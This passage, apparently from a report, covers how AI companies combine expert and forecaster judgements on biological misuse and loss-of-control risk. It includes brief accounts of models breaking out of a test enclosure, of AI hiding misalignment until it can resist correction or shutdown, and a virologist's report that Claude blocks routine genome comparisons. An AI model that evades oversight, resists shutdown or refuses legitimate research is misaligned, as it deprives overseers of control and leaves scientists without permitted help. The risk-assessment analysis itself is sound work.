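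Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistaken advice from the models explains part of the poor result, though they cannot tell how many of the misled participants would have failed at the bench anyway. Only someone who knows the right answer can find these errors in a transcript, and a good forecasting record would not help. The finding also matters for the next forecast, because the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which would have changed little if the only problem had been a lack of manual skill.

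Evidence from Britain also makes the trial look less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they used models as when they used the internet alone. This does not contradict the Active Site result, because it is easier to help someone write a plan than carry it out. But the institute also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, roughly as the virologists had expected.

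Neither result covers everyone a company worries about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describes someone with roughly that background. Most of Active Site's participants were still undergraduates and only half were studying a subject related to biology, so a forecaster who was right about them could be wrong about recent graduates. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote for METR (2026) that studies of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to run, because recruiting the teams and defining success are difficult. For new weapons, a company cannot yet check predictions against a comparable trial.

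### From laboratory skill to the chance of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A company that consulted only one of these people could have got a very different answer depending on whom it chose.

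This range was only slightly narrower among the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately. Their median was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Forecasters who agree about how many novices will succeed in a laboratory can still disagree about how many would ever try to make a weapon.

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a modest change given how surprised most of them had been, but it could be reasonable, because a forecaster who thinks that few terrorists want to start an epidemic would have no strong reason to react to news about laboratory skill.

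The forecasters thought that skill mattered. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of people without, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold advantage in the laboratory to roughly double the risk outside it. Their answers were also closer together in the second survey, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of them may just have moved towards the group.

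Righetti considers the trial very informative because it settled a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. The trial cannot establish how large the outbreak risk is. A 2028 without an outbreak would be consistent with both the 0.005% and the 1% forecasts, and it would take centuries of similar years to tell which was more accurate.

### A warning sign that arrived five years early

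The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey by the institute, published in 2025, that tied the risk to specific abilities researchers could test. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

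Most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best of five teams by April 2025. Specialists and generalists had made the same mistake. Laboratory experience did not help, presumably because the question was about how fast AI was improving.

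Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold. But in Parry and colleagues' survey later that year, the median estimate was 0.3% again. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, the results are hard to reconcile unless people had come to think the test score meant less than the earlier experts supposed.

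In the laboratory trial, participants in the group with models could use o3, which had met the experts' condition, but it did not noticeably help them finish the core tasks. The experts had probably expected an AI that could match a team of virologists on paper to help an amateur far more than o3 did.

The experts' views on safeguards may be more useful to a company than their absolute figures. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Even if both figures are far too high or too low, a company learns that the experts expect the two measures together to remove most of the added risk.

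### Extinction estimates from seven experts

Disagreement between specialists and generalists grows as the harm gets larger and rarer. The best-known evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity and encouraged them to persuade each other. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* sets out the biological results.

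Superforecasters and biological risk experts nearly agreed about natural diseases. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that one would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 0.85%. For engineered diseases, the figures were 0.8% and 3%. The groups differed a hundredfold on the risk of human extinction from an engineered disease, which superforecasters put at 0.01% and experts at 1%. This gap widened over months of argument, as the superforecasters' estimate fell by an order of magnitude between the first survey and the last while the experts' rose slightly.

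This is weak evidence that biologists in general disagree with forecasters. The tournament classified only 14 people as biological risk experts, eight of whom were graduate students, and only seven of them completed the final survey. With seven answers, the median is the fourth-highest person's number. The organisers had also recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, whose members are probably more worried than the average biologist. Williams says that the experts are unlikely to represent their field and that it is unclear which group to trust.

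The experts expected more biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did (3.4 against 2). But their median forecast for attacks with over 100,000 deaths was zero, lower than the superforecasters' figure, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' greater fear of catastrophe. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind a route the questions missed, such as an AI releasing a disease on purpose.

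A company can check whether an assessor's risk estimates are consistent without waiting for a disaster. It can ask each assessor for the overall probability of the disaster and the probability of each step that would lead there, then ask about any gap between the overall figure and what the steps imply. The assessor may have made a mistake, or may be worried about something missing from the threat model.

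### Generalists and the speed of AI

Both groups in the tournament thought AI and nuclear war were more likely than biology to cause a catastrophe. Some of their shorter-term AI forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the generalists did worse than the specialists on the AI ones.

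The participants had predicted how well AI would do on three written tests and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. On the MATH mathematics test, superforecasters had given the actual result a 9.3% chance and specialists 21.4%. Across all four measures, the average chance given to the actual outcome was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among specialists. Both groups expected too little progress, but the specialists' forecasts were closer.

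On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than specialists. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Specialists also expected nearly twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was a small fraction of either forecast.

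These results suggest that superforecasters tend to expect less change than specialists do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology disappoints and less accurate when it advances quickly. The same tendency may partly explain their success with the Active Site trial, where low forecasts turned out to be right. One trial is not enough to distinguish good judgement about novices from a general reluctance to predict dramatic results.

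Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. That assumption would be a poor guide to AI, where the next model can be much better than the last.

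After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with access to AI models would complete the core tasks if the laboratory trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures are probably too low, because the same kinds of people have underestimated AI before, and Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held the novices back.

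The tournament's results so far don't support adopting the views on catastrophe of the people with the best short-term forecasting records. The institute found correlations close to zero between beliefs about long-term risks and accuracy on the resolved questions, which included AI benchmarks and hydrogen prices. Excellent forecasters can therefore be found among both the worried and the unworried. Many of the resolved questions had little to do with catastrophe, however, and a longer record may yet reveal a link.

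### Keeping score inside a company

The case for including generalists is strongest for questions that will soon have an answer. A company planning an uplift trial could ask virologists, people who teach novices and superforecasters to record their predictions beforehand, then see who was right. Over several trials, it would learn whose predictions to rely on when there is no time to run one. Righetti recommends registering predictions in advance because they show how surprising a result is.

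Companies often don't have time to run a trial like Active Site's before releasing a model, because they usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and the developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, but in the months between trials a company would still depend on somebody's guess about how the newest model would change the result.

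Generalist forecasts are becoming easier to get. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. However, a company would have to be careful about asking a model to predict the dangers of its own successor, and accuracy on general questions is little evidence of accuracy on rare disasters.

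Nobody has compared specialists and generalists on loss of control as directly as the Active Site forecasts did. The tournament's AI questions come closest, and specialists did better on them, but those questions were about how capable AI would become, not whether a capable model would break a rule. Companies could gather evidence on rule-breaking forecasts with little extra work, because they already run thousands of tests of their models' behaviour. Before the next sandbox test, Anthropic could ask its alignment researchers, its security engineers and some outside generalists how often they expect the model to use credentials it should not have, and publish the forecasts with the result.

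## Viewpoint diversity: when differing views correct an error

Virologists and superforecasters disagreed about the laboratory trial partly because they knew different things. But people with the same training also disagree, so teaching assessors the same facts won't necessarily make them agree.

Two virologists might learn that a laboratory hid its location to use an AI model, and agree that a covert weapons programme would be three times as likely to do this as an ordinary laboratory. If the first had assumed that 1 in 10 such laboratories works on weapons, they should now put the chance that this one does at 25%. If the second had assumed 1 in 1,000, they should now put it at about 0.3%. Their estimates differ because of these starting assumptions, even though neither made an error in virology or arithmetic.

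They may also disagree about what to do. If banning an honest scientist were as bad as missing a weapons programme, a company should ban the account only if the chance of a weapons programme is above 50%. If missing the programme were 100 times as bad, the company should ban the account if the chance is above about 1%.

### Reactions to Anthropic's misuse report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses (chikungunya, bird flu and the family that includes smallpox) and two involved toxins. The users had got around the company's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic closed their accounts but did not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld their names, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New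 York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or earlier warning of a pandemic. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated weapons programme would look harmless, since only a clumsy attacker announces an intention to hurt people. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which had thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a fair lesson, but someone who relies on it heavily will find almost no research reassuring.

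The journal Science asked specialists about the cases. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article that draws on the Science story, reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, considered many and perhaps all of the experiments basic biology. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson, also a virologist, sees no reason to do the chikungunya work today except "to threaten or do harm". He has long criticized experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists have argued about since at least 2012, well before Claude was available.

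In a later commentary, Wain-Hobson wrote that, among those whose reactions appeared in Science, people from security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. He has taken a side in this dispute, and several of the experts who commented publicly do not fit his description.

In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Dnews reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic, warns that people may be overestimating how useful current models are for biological misuse. Both work on security or public health, yet they urge caution about the alarming interpretation. Kevin Esvelt, an academic biologist at MIT, is "very, very worried", although he agrees that none of the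 cases is evidence of an imminent attack. A few quotations cannot establish what a whole profession believes, but they show that a company would not get the full range of views by inviting one person from each field.

Wain-Hobson also complains that none of the experts in Science mentioned the users' efforts to hide who they were. Koblentz did discuss this with Gounder, saying that hiding could be a sign of a weapons programme, or just of scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. To tell the difference, he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An investigator who was already sure of the answer would have less reason to look for any of this.

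Andersen gives evidence of the opposite mistake. He says Claude can block even a request to compare the genomes of two Ebola strains, which is routine work for a virologist. A security specialist who never makes such requests might not realise how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

### How much laboratory skill protects the public

Biologists and security specialists also disagree about what stops attackers. Many sceptics stress the need for tacit knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. Several thought that general-purpose models could open sensitive biological work to more people. Others replied that tacit knowledge, unpredictable experiments and poor data still hold biology back, so it is hard to say how quickly AI will provide uplift. The federation warns policymakers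 not to assume that impressive answers mean real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

Other specialists think motive matters more than skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that having the skill to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make anyone want to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries instead about people who already want to kill and lack only the ability.

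The doctorate figure suggests that very few skilled people want to carry out an attack, but it does not settle this disagreement, because Amodei's concern depends on how many of the people who do want to would succeed if they had help. To estimate that, a company needs evidence about violent groups.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio raises a third possibility in the same article. Most tests measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work, and he thinks researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well. If planning and logistics are the main obstacle, a company could assess laboratory skill perfectly and still misjudge the risk.

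People who agree on the obstacle can still disagree about what proof to require. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background to develop weapons. Someone who wanted proof of uplift first would have waited. The later Active Site trial would not have settled this disagreement, because its estimate of uplift was too imprecise to prove either danger or safety.

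### Whether people will keep control of advanced AI

The equivalent dispute about loss of control is wider, because people disagree about what kind of thing an advanced AI system will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish an AI system's abilities from the power that people give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and are unlikely to give major roles to a system that behaves badly in minor ones. Engineers can already limit unreliable components through measures such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. In their view, people can therefore control an AI without giving it perfect goals.

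Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the case for worrying. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that can plan and understand their own situation, because such systems are useful. If a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, it may have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. It may also have reason to behave well until it has enough power to resist correction. Audits would then be weakest when people most needed them, because the system could anticipate the auditors.

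Carlsmith breaks the argument into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it. He gives a 65% chance that the necessary technology will arrive by 2070 and an 80% chance that people will have strong incentives to build it. He gives a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe systems will seek power in ways that do great damage. The last two steps are that this power-seeking grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%) and that the outcome is a catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%.

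Multiplying the probabilities helps to locate disagreements. A reader who accepted every other number but put the probability that safe systems are difficult to build at 5% instead of 40% would arrive at about 0.6%. Two assessors with final answers of 5% and 0.6% could then argue about that one step, which is more productive than arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

People who expect AI to stay controllable and people who don't can both explain the Hugging Face breach without changing their view. The first group can say that OpenAI's engineers had built a poor enclosure and that the company could still stop the breach and repair it. The second can reply that the models broke out during a test, and that more capable ones might hide a breakout better. The two groups could agree beforehand on what would count against each view. If improved containment kept failing as models advanced, that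 would weaken the first view. A long run of more capable models that stayed within their limits, even when they had no sign of being watched, would weaken the second.

Some apparent disagreements are about timing. Wain-Hobson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also quotes Matthias Kettemann of the University of Innsbruck, who says the most immediate risk is people misusing powerful AI, not an AI spontaneously deciding to wipe out humanity. Both could be right if misuse is the nearer danger and loss of control the larger one.

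### Why differing views might improve a judgement

The argument for a mixture of views has four premises, and a company gets the benefit only if all four hold. People often recommend such a mixture as if the benefit were obvious.

1. The evidence is compatible with several conclusions.
2. Assessors with the same training, data or assumptions tend to make the same mistakes.
3. Assessors who make different mistakes partly offset one another.
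4. The company's process lets their differences affect the result.

Biological risk meets the first condition. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. One reason, Steph Guerra of RAND explains, is that nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon by having someone build one. Smaller questions within a risk assessment, such as whether a model refused a request, do have clear answers. For those, a company needs a careful checker more than a second viewpoint.

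People can make the same mistake because they have read the same research, as well as because they have had the same training. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists meeting observed that research shaping policymakers' understanding in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. A virologist, an economist and a retired general who all relied on that research would all underestimate current models, despite their different backgrounds.

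Statisticians can calculate how much this kind of agreement is worth. Suppose all the assessors are equally accurate and any two assessors' errors have correlation *r*. Averaging *n* of them is then only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) assessors whose errors are uncorrelated. If *r* is 0.6, five assessors are worth about one and a half independent ones, and even a hundred are worth fewer than two. If *r* is 0.2, five are worth nearly three. A company with a panel of similar people would therefore gain more from replacing a few of them than from doubling the panel.

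The formula assumes that errors cancel out over many judgements. If everyone errs in the same direction, adding more people does not remove the error. Specialists and generalists both predicted that AI would match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, and no average of their forecasts would have been right.

The last premise is that the organisation lets differing views influence its conclusion. They have no effect if dissenters keep quiet, if a manager drafts the conclusion before hearing them, or if executives see only a single agreed rating. Some organisations assign a critic to argue against the emerging view, but this too achieves little unless decision-makers have to respond.

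### What averaging does to an error

For numerical estimates, an exact identity shows how differing views offset one another:

**squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates**

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average, so it measures how much the assessors disagree. The identity holds because each assessor's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between the estimate and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. In the sum of the squared errors, the terms that contain both parts cancel out.

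The median forecasts for the Active Site novices who had AI models provide an example. The true success rate was 5.2%.

| | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40 | 34.8 | 1,211.0 |
| Superforecasters | 16.2 | 11.0 | 121.0 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 28.1 | 22.9 | 524.4 |

The two squared errors average 666.0. Each forecast is 11.9 from the forecasts' average of 28.1, so the variance is 11.9 squared, or 141.6. Subtracting 141.6 from 666.0 gives 524.4, the squared error of the average.

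Averaging was therefore more accurate than the typical forecast, as it must be whenever the forecasts differ, but less accurate than the superforecasters alone. Both groups had guessed too high, and the virologists had guessed higher, so including their forecast moved the average further from the truth.

The result is better when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. Forecasts of 12 and 1 would have averaged 6.5, closer to the actual 5.2 than either forecast. With two forecasters, the average beats both if they err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. A company looking for a second opinion should therefore ask who is likely to be wrong in the other direction, not just who is likely to disagree.

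If the company had known that the superforecasters would do better, it should have used their forecast alone. But in 2025 it could easily have trusted the virologists instead, since they knew the work, and its squared error would have been more than twice that of the average forecast. Averaging mainly protects against choosing the wrong expert, so it becomes less valuable as a company builds a record of who tends to be right.

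### Hong and Page's theorem, and Thompson's criticism

Much of a risk assessment is a search for ways that harm could happen and for gaps in the safeguards, and the resulting lists can't be averaged. The best-known mathematical argument for diversity in this kind of work comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). The paper describes a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution and improves it until they get stuck. In a team, each member picks up where another got stuck, until nobody can make further progress.

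The theorem has three main assumptions. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point. Every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one type of solver. And one type performs better on average than all the others. Given these assumptions, if a large enough pool of solvers is drawn at random, a random team of a suitable size will outperform an equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

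Hong and Page's proof that a random team can outperform a team of top performers assumes a pool of problem solvers large enough to contain many copies of the best type. The team of top performers then consists entirely of these copies, which all get stuck in the same places, so the team does no better than one of its members. A large random team contains every type of solver, so somebody can always improve the solution until the team reaches the best one. In computer simulations, Hong and Page gave teams of ten a search problem with solutions scored up to 100, and the random teams finished about two points ahead of the teams of top performers.

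In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, although assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs it. Her more damaging criticism is that the conclusion is almost built into the assumptions, because the theorem compares a team of clones with a team guaranteed to contain someone who can take the next step. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists already use to stop search programs getting stuck, and provides no evidence about diversity among people.

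Page (2015) replied that the theorem shows diversity beats ability under certain conditions, not always. The philosopher Daniel Singer (2019) defended the original interpretation of the simulation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. He argued that the teams succeeded because their members searched in different ways, not because Hong and Page had picked them at random. Grim and colleagues (2019) varied the problem in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page had assigned values to solutions at random, so skill on one problem carried over poorly to the next. When similar solutions had similar values, as they often do in practice, teams of the best performers could win.

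Thompson is right that the theorem is no evidence about real committees, so a company cannot cite it as a reason to replace experts with randomly chosen people. Its more limited lesson is that a weaker assessor who gets stuck in different places can add something to a search when a second copy of the best assessor would add nothing. A group of laboratory scientists might list every technical obstacle to an attack and stop there. Someone who studies how terrorist groups organise could continue the list without being a better scientist than any of them.

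The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement. This is reasonable for a gap in a safeguard, because the person who finds it can usually demonstrate it, but less reasonable for a disputed scenario. Wain-Hobson and Andersen would probably disagree about whether adding the chikungunya case to a threat model made it better, so neither could continue from where the other had stopped.

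### False balance and views already refuted

A company that invites opposing views may give them more weight than the evidence justifies, as journalists have done with climate change. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although the scientific evidence strongly favoured human causes. A risk panel could make the same mistake by including one person who fears loss of control and one who dismisses it, then reporting that experts are evenly split.

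The objection is sound, but it applies to how a company weighs views, not to whether it hears them. A company can let someone argue their case in full and then give their view little weight in its estimate. It also should not treat the number of people on each side of its panel as evidence, since it chose the panel's members.

Wain-Hobson makes a related argument that academics would disagree so widely about a dangerous new ability that any consensus would arrive too late. This objection would be strong if a company had to wait for agreement, but Anthropic did not wait when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, or when it restricted many biological questions on its later model Fable 5. A company can decide in advance how much doubt is enough to act on, and let the debate continue after the safeguards are in place.

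The error identity shows why accuracy matters as well as diversity. Suppose the company had added a third forecaster to the Active Site example, who predicted that 90% of novices would succeed. The panel would have been far more diverse, with the variance rising from 141.6 to about 946. But the average forecast would have moved from 28.1 to 48.7, and its squared error would have more than tripled, from 524 to about 1,895, because the new forecast would have raised the forecasters' average squared error by much more than it raised the variance.

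A company should therefore give no weight to claims that the evidence has refuted. According to Transformer, early sceptics argued that language models could not give bad actors any knowledge that a search engine did not. If this is read as a claim about how much help people get in practice, the computer-based trial that Zhang reports refuted it for written work.

The sceptics who made this claim may still be right to doubt that written knowledge easily turns into laboratory success, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them along with it. A company can keep consulting them if, before each trial, it asks both them and the people who are most alarmed which result would change their minds.

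## Procedures for combining judgements that disagree

When sceptics and worriers give a company very different estimates of a model's risk, the company can try to bring them to agreement, calculate one number from their estimates, or work out where they differ and why. These aims can conflict. Pressure to agree may hide a dispute that executives ought to know about, and an average may be a figure that none of the assessors believes.

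The aim of combining judgements depends on the decision. A company that has promised to keep risk below a certain level needs a single estimate to compare with that level, whereas one choosing its next experiment needs to know where its assessors disagree. Agreement is valuable if the evidence supports it. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. Unanimity about a new model therefore deserves some suspicion.

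### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from military experts. A facilitator asks each participant for a written estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone a summary without names and asks for a new estimate. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for junior participants to contradict famous colleagues, who can also change their own estimates more easily.

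In an early experiment published by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but only about twice the lowest after five questionnaires. No such attack took place, so nobody could check whether the group had moved closer to the truth.

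The method's main weakness is that people may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out, and the final answers look the same either way. It is therefore unclear why forecasts narrowed after the Active Site trial. The facilitator also has a lot of influence, since a careless summary can leave out the best argument for an unpopular view. Participants with unusual views may get tired of defending them and drop out.

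Delphi can handle large panels, such as the 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For smaller panels, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses a Delphi variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them privately. They do not have to agree, and the researchers combine only the revised figures. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range, which helps to counter overconfidence.

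Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so Murray and colleagues also try using language models as simulated experts. Simulated experts cost little to consult, but copies of one model would share most of their errors.

### Cooke's method

A Delphi panel usually gives everyone equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. An analyst asks each expert roughly ten questions from their field that the analyst can already answer or will soon be able to. For each one, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

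The analyst then checks how often the true answer fell within each expert's range. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one answer in ten. If they miss four or more out of ten, the expert is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about 1% of the time. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the scores for accuracy and narrowness to get each expert's weight, excludes experts whose accuracy is too poor, and uses the weights to combine answers to the questions that matter.

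Cooke's method only works if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. A company could reasonably use people's forecasts of the Active Site trial to weight their forecasts of the next laboratory trial. It would have much less reason to weight their forecasts of an epidemic this way, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. With only ten test questions, luck also affects the weights, and one or two experts can end up with nearly all the influence, so that the combined forecast reflects little of the panel's variety.

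### The SSHAC process

In the 1980s, two groups of researchers estimated how severely earthquakes might shake nuclear power plants in the eastern United States, and got very different answers. The US government and the electricity industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better approach. In 1997, the committee concluded that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

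The committee's process separates the people who argue for a view from those who evaluate it. Proponents defend their models in workshops, while other specialists supply data. A small team of evaluators questions them and builds a logic tree, a branching set of weighted alternative assumptions. The evaluators must represent the whole range of technically defensible views, including those they reject. In the more thorough versions, a review panel follows the work from the start, so it can object before the results are final.

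An evaluator of biological risk who believed that the need for manual skill protects the public would still have to include a branch in which it gives little protection, and justify that branch's weight. A Delphi participant with the same belief could simply give a low risk estimate.

A full study can take years, which is too long for a decision about releasing a model. A company could avoid this delay by building the tree once for each threat model and revising only the weights for each new AI model. Somebody also has to decide which views are defensible, which is a harder problem. Seismologists share data and methods that help them do this, but Carlsmith's critics and supporters might disagree about whether the other side's view on loss of control belongs in the tree at all.

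### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design a study together. They agree in advance on a test that both sides consider fair, sometimes with a neutral arbiter, and usually publish the result jointly.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because they had to argue over every choice of method. But serious conflicts were rare, and most thought that working this way improved the research. The scholars seldom abandoned their original theory, although many better understood when each side's theory held. All had finished or nearly finished their projects, and people whose collaborations collapsed might be less positive.

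The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on AI risk in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. All the concerned participants were specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

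The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Not all of this small movement was due to persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the growing attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar outcome from the institute's 2022 tournament, even though participants had incentives to share good arguments.

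The project was more successful at mapping the disagreement. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even this crux was ambiguous, because avoiding shutdown could mean renting servers from several cloud companies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

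Most of the disagreement came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause some kind of severe harm within a thousand years. The median estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

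A company should therefore not expect a few more years of evidence to settle the question. But it may not need an answer before acting, because many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

### How the pooling rule changes the answer

If assessors still disagree, a company that needs one number must choose a formula for combining their forecasts. Suppose three people gave forecasts of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, which match the spread of answers in Parry and colleagues' outbreak survey. The arithmetic mean would be 0.435%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) would be about 0.11%.

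The table also shows what happens if one of the three gives a more extreme answer.

| | Original forecasts | Lowest falls to 0.0005% | Highest rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.435% | 0.434% | 3.435% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

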